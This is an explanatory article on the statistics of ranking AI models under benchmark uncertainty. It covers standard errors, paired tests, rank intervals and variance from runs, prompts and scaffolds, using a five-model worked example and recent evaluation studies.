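# How to rank AI models when benchmark scores carry wide uncertainty

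## Scores, ranks and what makes a ranking honest

A leaderboard is a public table that ranks AI models by how well they do on a test, called a benchmark. A benchmark is usually a fixed set of tasks, such as exam questions, programming jobs or documents to analyse. Each model attempts every task, a program or a judge scores each attempt, and the operator sorts the models by their average scores. Developers quote these rankings when they release a model, buyers use them to choose one, and regulators and researchers cite them as evidence of what AI can do.

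The averages carry error because a benchmark holds a limited number of tasks, and another set of equally good tasks would have given somewhat different scores. Sorting models by average hides this error, since two models take first and second place whether they are a tenth of a point apart or twenty points apart. Statisticians met the same problem when ranking hospitals and schools, and researchers now have several ways to account for the error in a ranking. They can compute intervals for a model's position, resample the data, use fuzzy numbers (imprecise quantities with a degree of possibility attached to each value), or fit ratings to head-to-head contests.

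Current leaderboards usually combine several benchmarks. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 of the testing company's Intelligence Index as a weighted average of nine benchmarks. One has 3,000 questions and counts for 15% of the index, as does a set of 70 scientific computing tasks. A set of 40 hard science problems counts for 10%. These weights have little to do with the number of questions or tasks in each benchmark, which governs the error in its score.

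### Five models and 400 tasks

Suppose five models, A to E, attempt the same 400 tasks, and each answer is marked right or wrong. They score 74, 72, 71, 66 and 58%.

The standard error of a score is the typical distance between the observed score and the true one, where the true score is what the model would get over the whole pool of tasks that these 400 represent. (Treating the tasks as a sample from a pool is already a choice about which noise to count.) For right-or-wrong tasks the formula, as Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it, is

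SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

with p the score and n the number of tasks. For model A that is √(0.74 × 0.26 / 400), or 2.2 percentage points. Halving the error takes four times as many tasks.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score. If an evaluator repeatedly drew new sets of 400 tasks and computed an interval from each, about 95% of those intervals should contain the true score. The share that actually contains it is called the coverage, and it can fall below 95% when the formula's assumptions fail.

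| Model | Tasks right | Score | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 296 | 74% | 2.2 | 69.7 to 78.3 |
| B | 288 | 72% | 2.2 | 67.6 to 76.4 |
| C | 284 | 71% | 2.3 | 66.6 to 75.4 |
| D | 264 | 66% | 2.4 | 61.4 to 70.6 |
| E | 232 | 58% | 2.5 | 53.2 to 62.8 |

Four hundred tasks is a lot for a benchmark in 2026. On the 40-problem science set in the Artificial Analysis index, a model that solved half the problems with one attempt at each would have a standard error of 7.9 points, compared with 0.9 on the 3,000-question set. Artificial Analysis runs each of the 40 problems five times, which reduces the error from a model's inconsistency between attempts but not the error from having only 40 problems.

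### Comparing two models on the same tasks

The data are enough to distinguish A from D, even though their intervals overlap between 69.7 and 70.6. The difference between two scores has its own standard error, so the overlap of their intervals is a poor guide to whether the scores differ.

If A and D had attempted different tasks, the error of their 8-point difference would combine the two separate errors: √(2.19² + 2.37²), or 3.2 points. But they attempted the same tasks, and models tend to find the same tasks hard. Suppose the correlation between any two models' results across tasks is 0.5. Then A and D are both right on about 237 of the 400 tasks and both wrong on about 77. Those 314 tasks contribute nothing to the gap between them. It rests on the other 86, of which A wins about 59 and D about 27. A paired comparison works from these task-by-task differences, so luck that helps or hurts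 both models alike drops out. In Miller's formula,

SE(A − D) = √( SE_A² + SE_D² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_D )

where r is the correlation. With r = 0.5 the standard error falls from 3.2 to 2.3 points, and the 95% interval for A's lead runs from 3.5 to 12.5. Nobody had to run another task to get this.

Real leaderboards show correlations close to 0.5. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, reanalysed 40 pairs of models from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard and found that a paired test needed fewer tasks than an unpaired one by a median factor of 2.15. In theory, that factor is 1/(1 − r), so the median corresponds to a correlation of about 0.53. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, examined more than a hundred thousand pairs and found that, as a rule of thumb, the paired standard error of a difference is about as large as the standard error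 of one model's score. For two models with similar scores, this implies a correlation of about 0.5. Wang calculates that two typical models must differ by 11 points on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, to be told apart without pairing, and by 8 points with it.

A pair of models is resolved when there is enough data to determine which model ranks higher at a stated error rate. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses the standard criterion that the confidence interval for the difference between the two models must lie entirely above or entirely below zero. The results for the pairs that matter among the five models are below.

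| Pair | Difference | Paired standard error | 95% interval | Tasks needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A − B | 2 | 2.2 | −2.4 to 6.4 | about 3,900 |
| A − C | 3 | 2.2 | −1.4 to 7.4 | about 1,700 |
| B − C | 1 | 2.3 | −3.4 to 5.4 | about 16,000 |
| A − D | 8 | 2.3 | 3.5 to 12.5 | about 260 |
| B − D | 6 | 2.3 | 1.5 to 10.5 | about 470 |
| C − D | 5 | 2.3 | 0.5 to 9.5 | about 680 |
| D − E | 8 | 2.4 | 3.3 to 12.7 | about 290 |

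A, B and C each lead E by 13 points or more, so those pairs are resolved too. Seven of the ten pairs are now resolved when each is judged alone. Without pairing, only five would be, because B − D and C − D would drop out. Judging ten pairs at once requires a stricter standard than judging one, and C − D only narrowly meets the standard for one.

The last column gives the number of tasks needed to detect a true gap of the displayed size with 80% power, meaning that the test would find it significant four times in five. Kotawala proposes this stricter requirement as a routine check on leaderboards. C − D passes the ordinary criterion on 400 tasks but would need 680 to pass this one. Real leaderboards have such borderline cases even when the benchmark is large. On HellaSwag, which has 10,042 tasks, gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B scored 0.46 points apart. One standard test gave a p-value (the chance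 of a gap at least that large between equally good models) of 0.049 and another gave 0.054, so whether the gap counts as significant at the 0.05 threshold depends on the test used.

With pairing, the error belongs to a pair of models, so a leaderboard with one row per model has no place to show it. Wang gives the example of two models that answer almost alike and a third that answers very differently. The score difference between the first two is much less noisy than the difference between either of them and the third, so no single error bar per model can be right for both comparisons.

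### Why a rank is harder to estimate than a score

A model's true rank is one plus the number of models that are truly better. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) uses this definition. The observed rank is the same count made on the observed scores. Unlike a score, a rank depends on all the models, so an error in B's score can make A's rank wrong. A rank can also change without any error. If a sixth model with a true score of 73% joins the table, every model from B down drops one place even though its own score hasn't changed.

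Small changes in scores can also swap the ranks of two models whose scores are close, even though they barely change what the reader learns about either model. B leads C by four tasks out of 400. If B had missed two more tasks and C had solved three more, C would be ahead, a reversal called a flip.

If the observed scores were exactly the true ones, C would outscore B about one time in three on a fresh set of 400 tasks, and B would outscore A a little less than one time in five. The order A, B, C would recur only about half the time, even though each model's score would typically move by only about two points.

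A model with a less precise score can have a more certain rank. E has the largest standard error of the five, but its rank is the most certain because its nearest neighbour is 8 points away. A's first place is in doubt even though A has the smallest standard error.

If A, B and C were exactly equal, the definition above would give all three rank one, because no model would be truly better than any of them. The usual convention instead gives each the whole set of ranks from one to three. *An improvement of Tukey's HSD with application to ranking institutions* (2017) justifies this on the grounds that the order among tied competitors is arbitrary, and that a tiny change in true performance could produce any rank in the set. More tasks shrink the error of each score, but the observed order of two equal models remains a coin toss at 400 tasks and at 400,000. No two models are likely to be exactly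 equal, but nearly equal models behave in much the same way on any benchmark of realistic size.

### Honesty, stability and resolution

A method for ranking under uncertainty can report an interval of positions for each model, a set of tiers (groups whose internal order is unclear from the data), a probability for each position, or a plain list. Whether the result is trustworthy depends on three properties, whichever form it takes.

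A ranking method is honest if its intervals contain the true ranks at least as often as stated, which for 95% intervals means at least 95% of the time. This guarantee may be marginal, applying to each model's rank separately, or simultaneous, applying to all the ranks at once. Five intervals with 95% marginal coverage may all be correct as little as 75% of the time. A buyer who looks at the whole table and then picks the leader therefore needs simultaneous coverage. The buyer should also expect the top observed score to tend to overstate that model's true performance, an effect called the winner's curse.

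Nobody knows the true ranks on a real leaderboard, so researchers measure coverage in simulations where they set the true scores. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) simulated leaderboards of 10 and 30 models in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*. One common interval, built by resampling the data, covered the true ranks 98% of the time when no models were tied, but 66% of the time when some were. A method can therefore look reliable when models are far apart and fail when they are close, which is when readers most need it.

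A ranking is stable if fresh data of the same kind would give a similar ranking. Evaluators can check this on real results by splitting the tasks in half or collecting new ones. Stability is weaker evidence than coverage, because a consistent error, such as a judge always favouring long answers, will produce the same wrong order every time.

Resolution means that the method still separates models that differ. Without this requirement, the other two are trivial to meet, because a method that ranked every model in the example "somewhere from first to fifth" would never be wrong and would never change its answer. The plain sort separates models as much as possible by giving each one a unique place, but for these five models it has about an even chance of producing the same order on new tasks.

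Several measures of resolution are in use. In their simulations, Neuhof and Benjamini report the average width of the rank intervals alongside coverage, so that readers can see whether a method improves one by worsening the other. The German public-sector benchmark *MÖVE* (2026) reports three measures: the width of the score intervals relative to the spread of scores, the share of neighbouring models whose intervals do not overlap, and the size of the group that is statistically level with the leader. In the five-model example, the intervals of all four neighbouring pairs overlap, so the second measure would be zero. The paired differences separate two of the four pairs, C from D and D from E. A leading group formed by overlap with A's interval contains A, B, C and D, while one formed from paired differences contains only A, B and C. Using paired differences recovers most of the resolution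 lost by reading overlaps, without making the ranking less honest.

Even with the right test, many pairs of models on real leaderboards remain unresolved. Of the 40 Open LLM Leaderboard pairs, 11 do not meet Kotawala's 80% power criterion, nor do 4 of the 9 neighbouring pairs in the top ten of MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with 12,032 questions.

With enough data, a ranking method will also separate models whose difference is too small to matter to anyone. Neuhof and Benjamini ranked 15 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. They counted every combination of question and prompt wording as a separate observation, which understates the uncertainty, and every model received a rank interval of a single position. When they required a lead of more than 2 percentage points (an indifference margin) before calling one model better, the intervals overlapped again. The user of the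 ranking has to decide how large a gap matters, since statistics cannot determine it.

### Practice in 2026

As recently as November 2024, Miller described error bars as "noticeably absent" from question-and-answer benchmarks. The paper recommended reporting standard errors and comparing models on task-level differences, which was elementary advice by the standards of other sciences. That advice is now the starting point. In January 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, released a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* for comment. According to the trade publication ExecutiveGov, the draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors in place of bare scores. A month later, NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguished accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider pool of similar questions. The two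 need different intervals. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is backed by ten governments and the bodies they fund. It tells evaluators to consider statistical power when choosing the number of tasks, but it does not cover how to interpret the results.

Guidance on ranks comes mostly from researchers and leaderboard operators. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, argues that looking at overlapping error bars does not show which model is best. Arawjo's software reports intervals for the differences between models, widened so that they hold for all pairs at once, and groups statistically tied models into bands. Arena, which ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers, now shows a "rank spread" beside each model's position,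 giving the best and worst rank it could hold.

*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, found that statistical testing was rare, and according to Arawjo, only 16% of benchmark papers include any statistics. Many published results also leave out details needed to repeat the test. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) audited about 102,000 results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun them.

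Where error bars do appear, they may be too short. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Solomon Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. If that held for model A, its standard error would be between 3.7 and 5.5 points instead of 2.2.

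## Which sources of variation are counted

Error bars are too short when the evaluator leaves out something that would change if the test were repeated. Repeating a test could mean running the same models again on the same tasks, drawing new tasks, rewording the prompts, or moving to new subjects. The width of the interval around a score depends on which kind of repeat the evaluator assumes, and so does the number of model pairs the evaluator can tell apart.

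### This benchmark, or tasks like these

NIST AI 800-3 (February 2026) defines "benchmark accuracy" as accuracy on a benchmark's own tasks and "generalized accuracy" as accuracy on the wider pool of similar tasks. The standard errors given earlier for models A to E were for generalized accuracy.

When benchmark accuracy is the target, repeating the evaluation means running the same tasks again, so only the model's answers can change. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. A deterministic model, which always gives the same answers, has no such error, so if it beats another deterministic model by one correct answer, it is truly better on that benchmark. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, includes a flowchart that sends evaluators of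 deterministic systems to a box reading "No need for statistics". That advice is good for benchmark accuracy but bad for generalized accuracy. In Wang's example, two models answer 50 and 52 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly. Even if both are deterministic, each count has a standard deviation of about five questions over fresh sets of 100, so a new set could easily reverse their order.

NIST leaves the choice of target to the evaluator. Wang suggests that the fixed set is the right target when the evaluator cares about those particular tasks, as with a driving theory test whose questions are public or a list of important open problems. Most people who consult a leaderboard want a model for tasks that aren't in the benchmark, so generalized accuracy is the usual target for a ranking.

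The choice of which variation to count can change which pairs of models can be told apart statistically. NIST tested 22 models on three benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. It also warns that the ordinary standard error, the standard deviation divided by √n, gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy.

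### What extra runs can remove

Suppose a model attempts N tasks, with R runs on each. The variance of its average score, which is the square of the standard error, is

Var(score) = σ_b² / N + σ_w² / (N × R)

The between-task variance, σ_b², measures how much the model's chance of success differs between tasks. The within-task variance, σ_w², measures how much its results differ between runs on the same task. For right-or-wrong tasks, σ_w² is the average of p(1 − p) across tasks, where p is the chance of success on a task, so it is close to zero when the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails each task.

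R, the number of runs per task, appears only in the within-task term. With unlimited runs, the evaluator would know the model's exact chance of success on each of the N tasks but would learn nothing about tasks outside the benchmark. Only a larger N shrinks the between-task term. For accuracy on the benchmark itself, the tasks are fixed, so the between-task term drops out and unlimited runs would reduce the error to zero.

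Model A scored 74%, which gives a total variance of 0.74 × 0.26, or 0.192, for one run on one task. Suppose a quarter of this is within-task variance. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured about that share for the median model on a set of programming problems. The standard errors for model A, in percentage points, would be:

| Runs per task | Total attempts | Error for tasks like these | Error for these 400 tasks |
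|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 25 | 10,000 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| Unlimited | | 1.9 | 0 |

Running 800 tasks once each would reduce the error for tasks like these to 1.6 points, using fewer than half as many attempts as the five-run design.

Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models on 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a site for programming practice. They ran each model five times per problem with each of two prompts, for a total of 15,840 runs. An official judge program marked every solution, so marking added little error. Unlimited runs would narrow the confidence interval by at most 14% for the median model and 23% for the model that gained most. More runs would help so little because, on average, a model's five runs on a problem all succeeded or all failed about 80% of the time.

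Pooling five runs on each of 99 problems as if they were 495 independent results gives GPT-4.1 an interval 8.6 points wide. The interval should be 18.2 points wide if it is meant to allow for new problems, and 4.1 if it covers only those 99. In simulations based on three of the models, pooled 95% intervals contained the score on the wider population of problems only 60 to 72% of the time. Intervals from resampling whole problems, along with the runs within each, contained it about 95% of the time.

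Resampling whole problems, with the same ones used for every model, left 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on the leaderboard unresolved, and the top three models could not be put in order. This count depends slightly on the random numbers used in the resampling, and was 13 in 5 of 50 repeats. It depends much more on whether the ranking is meant to cover only the 99 problems or problems in general. A rough calculation from the interval widths in the paper suggests that 9 of the 15 pairs would be resolved in the first case and 3 in the second.

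The authors acknowledge that "problems in general" is a loose idea here, since they took the most recent free problems on the site instead of sampling from a defined population. Their results also come from a single temperature, 0.3. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words, and 0.3 is fairly low. A higher temperature would produce more run-to-run noise to average away.

More tasks are not always the better purchase. Writing and checking a new problem costs money, while another run costs only computing time. If a problem costs c_p and a run costs c_g, the number of runs per problem that gives the most precision for a fixed budget is

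R* = √( (σ_w² / σ_b²) × (c_p / c_g) )

On this benchmark, a second run per problem becomes worthwhile once a problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a run, and five runs are best when it costs about 88 times as much. Zhou and colleagues recommend two or three runs per problem in a pilot regardless of cost, because a single run per problem cannot separate the variance between problems from the variance between runs.

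### Runs matter more when comparing models

Wang's results seem to show the opposite. Wang found that in paired comparisons on many benchmarks, rerunning the models usually added more noise than the choice of tasks did, so averaging several runs could make a test much more sensitive. On HumanEval, averaging away the run noise reduced the smallest gap that a paired test could detect between two typical models from 8 points to between 2 and 4.

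Pairing two models' scores by task cancels much of the between-task variance in the gap between them, but not the run noise, which is independent for the two models. In the five-model example, run noise accounts for a quarter of the variance in each score but about half of the variance in the gap between A and B. Unlimited runs of each task would cut the standard error of A's score by 13% and the standard error of its lead over B by 29%.

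Temperature also affects which source of noise dominates. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, task noise dominated at a temperature of 0.2 and run noise at 0.8, while their total stayed about the same. Wang's general finding applies to temperatures between 0.7 and 1, well above the setting that Zhou and colleagues used.

More runs per task would establish A's lead over B on these 400 tasks, but not on tasks in general. With five runs per task, the 95% interval for the lead on these 400 tasks would be 0.6 to 3.4 points, which excludes zero, so A could be ranked above B. For tasks in general, the interval would be −1.4 to 5.4 points, and it would include zero even with unlimited runs.

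### Two sets of error bars on one leaderboard

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a recent coding benchmark, reports both run-to-run and task-sampling intervals. Engineers wrote its 100 software tasks in real codebases, and incomplete solutions receive partial credit. Seven models attempted each task five times. The run-to-run interval covers only variation in the models' behaviour on these 100 tasks. The task-sampling interval accounts for how scores could change with a different set of tasks, and also includes the run noise left after averaging five runs.

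| Model | Score | Task-sampling interval | Run-to-run interval | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3 | ±4.7 | ±1.9 | 2.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7 | ±5.5 | ±1.5 | 3.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5 | ±3.7 | ±0.4 | 9.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0 | ±4.3 | ±1.5 | 2.9 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 33.5 | ±3.3 | ±1.4 | 2.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.5 | ±3.7 | ±1.4 | 2.6 |
| Grok 4.6 | 32.2 | ±3.5 | ±1.2 | 2.9 |

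Vrdoljak and colleagues describe the task-sampling intervals as two to ten times wider than the run-to-run intervals. For six of the seven models the ratio is between two and four. The exception is Claude Fable 5.1, whose run-to-run interval of ±0.4 points is probably too narrow. Its results on the same task varied more than any other model's, with an average standard deviation of 16.9 points, so averaging 500 runs should leave an interval of at least ±1.5. The ±0.4 interval comes from only the model's overall scores in five rounds of runs, which happened to be close together. Wang advises estimating run noise from the results on each task instead. In a simulated example with 100 tasks and five runs, the estimate based on overall scores had about 500 times the variance of the estimate based on per-task results.

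Whether Claude Opus 5.5 ranks clearly above GPT-6 Astra depends on which interval is used. Their run-to-run intervals don't overlap, and Opus is probably better on these 100 tasks. But the paired interval for its 3.6-point lead, found by resampling tasks, runs from −1.4 to 9.7, so the results don't settle which model is better on coding tasks of this kind. More runs would not change that, because removing all the run noise would shorten the interval by only about a tenth. Detecting a true gap of 3.6 points with 80% power would take about 480 tasks. The paired tests do separate these two models from Fable, Fable from Gemini, and Gemini from the bottom three, which makes four tiers.

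Even the wider intervals may be too narrow, because they treat the 100 tasks as independent draws. Only 17 engineers wrote the tasks in the final set, and tasks by the same person may resemble each other. Miller found that allowing for groups of related questions more than tripled the standard error in some cases. The makers chose these tasks because they were difficult for current models, so the results apply to similarly hard tasks and not to coding work in general.

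### Subjects and prompt wordings

Benchmarks often group related questions by subject. For the MMLU study described earlier, Neuhof and Benjamini sampled 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects and used the models' answers to 100 wordings of each question. They computed rank intervals with marginal coverage from paired tests between models (the next section explains how).

The average gap between two models was the same in every analysis, but the analyses used different units. A unit is what the test treats as one independent observation. The test divides the average gap by its standard error, which depends on the number of units and how much the gap varies between them.

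| Unit | Number of units | What a repeat would redraw | Rank intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each subject, question and wording | 570,000 | Single observations, treated as unrelated | One position for every model |
| Wording | 100 | New wordings, same subjects and questions | Nearly the same as above |
| Subject | 57 | New subjects with their own questions | Overlapping |

When subjects were the units, any of three models could have ranked fourth, because the models' relative strengths varied more between subjects than between wordings. In virology, for example, almost all the models were level, while in clinical knowledge they fell into several groups. The smaller number of units was not the cause, since a random 57 of the 100 wordings still gave nearly the same ranks as the full set.

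The overlapping ranks are the better guide to how the models would compare in a subject outside MMLU. They treat the benchmark's 57 subjects as a random sample of all subjects, although its creators picked them. That assumption is still much easier to accept than the assumption that 100 wordings of one question are 100 independent pieces of evidence.

The stable ranks across wordings do not mean that wording is harmless. They describe an average over 100 wordings, and a leaderboard that uses only one has ten times the standard error from this source. Adding tasks won't reduce it, as Solomon Messing argues in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), and the same goes for the choice of judge and temperature. If an evaluator applies P wordings to every task, the variance gains a third term:

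Var(score) = σ_b² / N + σ_w² / (N × R) + σ_p² / P

Here σ_p² is the variance in the score across prompt wordings. N does not appear in this term because a prompt template that suits a model helps it on every task.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) splits the variance in scores into task difficulty, sensitivity to the prompt, and differences between runs, and treats each change of wording as belonging to one task. If an evaluator rewords each task separately, the effects of wordings that raise scores and wordings that lower them tend to cancel as tasks are added. Whether adding tasks reduces the error from wording therefore depends on whether all the tasks share a template.

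### The software around the model

Agents add another source of variation. A model working as an agent needs a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and turns its output into actions, and some models work better with one scaffold than another. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured this on 22 agent benchmarks. Their main measure is reliability, the share of the variance in models' average scores that comes from lasting differences between the models. With N tasks and S scaffolds it is

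reliability = σ_M² / ( σ_M² + σ_MT² / N + σ_MS² / S + σ_e² / (N × S) )

where σ_M² is the variance between models, σ_MT² reflects models doing unusually well or badly on particular tasks, σ_MS² reflects models suiting particular scaffolds, and σ_e² is what remains. Unlimited tasks leave the scaffold term, σ_MS² / S, untouched.

In nine of the benchmarks, analysed separately, the reliability of model rankings ranged from 0.15 to 0.84. Adding unlimited tasks would have raised reliability by at most 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, which already has 300 web-browsing tasks, it would have risen from 0.148 to 0.153. Rankings of complete systems, each a model with its scaffold, had reliabilities between 0.94 and 0.99 on the same data. So a buyer choosing a finished product can trust these rankings far more than someone who wants to know which underlying model is best. The reliability estimates for models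 are rough because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds.

Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the projected reliability of a general model ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75. As with MMLU's subjects, this is because a model's advantage confined to one benchmark affects the ranking less when there are nine.

### Estimating ability and difficulty together

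So far each interval has come from averages. NIST proposes a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates how able each model is and how hard each task is from the same results. In its simplest form,

logit(p) = ability of the model − difficulty of the task

where p is the chance of success and logit(p) is the logarithm of p / (1 − p). A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. If its ability is one unit higher, it succeeds 73% of the time. The word "mixed" refers to treating the difficulties as random draws, usually from a bell curve. To estimate generalized accuracy, the evaluator averages the model's chance of success over that whole curve, including difficulties that no task in the benchmark happens to have.

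On GPQA-Diamond this gave accuracy estimates similar to the plain averages, with narrower intervals. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions. The curve must describe the difficulties well, results must be independent once ability and difficulty are known, and in this simple form a hard task must be equally hard for every model. The last assumption fits ExpertCrowd-SWE poorly. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra differ by 40 points or more on 14 of its 100 tasks, with Opus ahead on eight and GPT-6 on six. A single difficulty per task cannot describe such large gaps in both directions. Hardy and colleagues use a statistical model of the same family but allow for these gaps by adding a term for each combination of AI model and task.

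NIST also uses the fitted models to separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The AI models it tested averaged about 83% on each of two parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tests. One part has questions about simple tables, and the other has questions about whether arguments are logically valid. On the table questions, the AI models were more consistent when a question was repeated, but their accuracy varied more from question to question. With one run per question, the usual standard error would be about the same for both parts, since it depends only on the score and the number of questions. Repeating each question more times would reduce uncertainty more on the logic part, while adding new questions would reduce it more on the table part.

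Luettgau and colleagues designed HiBayES for evaluations that may have fewer than 20 results per group because a single agent task can cost hundreds of dollars. It uses hierarchical Bayesian models, which treat related groups, such as the subjects in a benchmark, as draws from a common distribution. Through partial pooling, each group's estimate moves towards the average of the others, and moves further when the group has little data.

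The hierarchical model also changes how much each group of questions counts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. A plain average of all the answers gives about 78%, mostly because there were more reasoning questions. The hierarchical model puts overall performance about midway between the two scores, with a wide interval because they differ so much.

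The evaluator must also supply priors, which state what values are plausible before any data are collected. In this example, the prior implies that coding and reasoning differ by perhaps 0.1 or 0.2 logits, though the real difference was about 1.8. Thousands of answers outweighed the prior, but with only 20 per subject, a prior that tight would have pulled the two estimates close together. Luettgau and colleagues recommend simulating data from the priors before fitting the model, to check whether the results look reasonable.

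A statistical model of repeated attempts may need to allow for agents that either always or never solve a particular task. On GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI assistants, most success rates over ten attempts were near 0 or 100%. An ordinary binomial model predicts more results in between. A beta-binomial model fitted the GAIA results better because it gives each task its own chance of success, drawn from a distribution that can be concentrated near 0 and 100%.

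HiBayES includes a rule that treats two models as equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. This could mislead anyone ranking models, because a model tested on ten tasks can have so little data that its interval contains that of a thoroughly tested rival. Such a comparison is unresolved. Showing that two models are equally good requires an interval for the difference between them that is narrow enough to rule out any gap that matters.

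## Confidence intervals for ranks

Intervals for the differences between models lead directly to intervals for their ranks. Suppose the data settle that *a* of the M models on a leaderboard are better than model X and that *b* are worse. Then

best possible rank of X = a + 1

worst possible rank of X = M − b

If two of the five example models are better than D and one is worse, D must be third or fourth. All the rank intervals below are built by counting this way. They differ in how much evidence is needed to treat a pair as resolved, which determines how often they miss the true rank.

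### The overlap rule

The "rank spread" that Arena publishes treats two models as resolved when their score intervals do not overlap. A model's best rank is one plus the number of models whose lower limits are above the model's upper limit. Its worst rank is one plus the number of other models whose upper limits are above the model's lower limit. The best rank assumes that the model scores at the top of its interval and every rival at the bottom of theirs, and the worst rank assumes the reverse. Arena fits its scores to votes, as a later section explains, but the rule works for any scores that have intervals.

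D's interval runs from 61.4 to 70.6. Its best rank is 1 because no other model has a lower limit above 70.6 (the highest is A's, at 69.7). Its worst rank is 5 because no other model has an upper limit below 61.4 (the lowest is E's, at 62.8). Under this rule, D could therefore hold any rank after 400 tasks. A, B and C could each rank from 1 to 4, and E could rank 4 or 5.

The overlap rule resolves so little because it requires a gap larger than the sum of the two intervals' half-widths. For A and D, that sum is 1.96 × (2.19 + 2.37), or 8.9 points, but A leads by only 8. A single paired test requires a gap of only 4.5 points. When two models have equal standard errors and their results have a correlation of 0.5, the overlap rule always requires twice the gap that a paired test does.

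That extra strictness gives some protection when a reader compares many models, but the amount is accidental because the rule does not depend on the number of models. If scores are independent and have equal standard errors, two intervals stop overlapping when the gap between the scores reaches 2.77 standard errors of the difference. That gap is just enough to get all the ranks right 95% of the time with five models, but too small with six or more. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5, the required gap rises to 3.92 standard errors of the difference, which is enough for more than 30 models.

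The overlap rule can have a proper coverage guarantee if the score intervals hold jointly. Klein, Wright and Wieczorek (2020) proposed this construction for official statistics in *A joint confidence region for an overall ranking of populations*, with the US Census Bureau's ranking of states by travel time to work as one example. For the five models, joint 95% intervals extend 2.58 standard errors to each side instead of 1.96. The spreads stay the same, so the overlap rule is valid here but distinguishes models poorly. A later Census Bureau report, *A Joint Confidence Region for a Ranking Based on Differences* (2024), replaces the individual intervals with intervals for differences and checks which of them include zero.

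On Arena's own data, the overlap rule errs in the other direction, making some rank intervals too narrow. Neuhof and Benjamini compared the rank spreads of 45 models, each with more than 2,000 recorded contests, with intervals built from tests corrected for multiple comparisons, described below. By a count of their results, the two agree for 23 models, and the tested interval is wider for 21 and narrower for one. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, has a spread of 27 to 32 and a tested interval of 25 to 35. Arena's voters don't judge all the models on a common set of tasks, so the overlap rule probably loses much less there by ignoring pairing, and with 45 models its lack of a correction for multiple comparisons starts to matter.

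Arena also tells readers to treat two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap. In the example, A's spread ends at 4 and E's begins at 4, so A and E would count as tied although 16 points separate them. Rank intervals can overlap even when the data are sufficient to tell the two models apart, and a leaderboard that shows only the intervals doesn't let readers see when this happens.

### Testing one model against its rivals

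The methods in Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues (2024), implemented in the R package *csranks*, build rank intervals from score differences. To find a rank interval for D, the analyst computes its gap to each rival and the paired standard error of that gap. Each gap gets an interval of plus or minus c standard errors, with c large enough that all four intervals contain the true gaps at once 95% of the time. To find c, the software simulates many sets of random errors with the same correlations as the real scores and records the largest gap in each set, measured in standard errors. It sets c to the value that 95% of these maxima fall below. A rival counts as better or worse than D only if its interval lies wholly on one side of zero.

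Holm's correction needs only the p-values of the paired tests, and it works however those tests are correlated. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With four tests at an error rate of 5%, the smallest must be at most 0.05/4, the next at most 0.05/3, and so on, and the analyst stops at the first failure. For D:

| Rival | Gap in points | p-value | Holm's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
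| A | 8 | 0.0005 | 0.0125 |
| E | 8 | 0.0009 | 0.0167 |
| B | 6 | 0.009 | 0.025 |
| C | 5 | 0.031 | 0.05 |

All four comparisons pass. Three models are better than D and one is worse, so D ranks fourth. The overlap rule could not exclude any position for D.

This is a marginal guarantee, suited to someone who chose D as the model of interest before seeing the results. Each interval is valid for its own model, but the procedure doesn't ensure that intervals for different models are consistent with each other. When it is applied to C, the gap to D comes second in C's list, after the gap to E, so its p-value of 0.031 is compared with a threshold of 0.0167 and is not significant. C therefore gets ranks 1 to 4, which leaves open that C is no better than D, even though D's interval implies that C is better.

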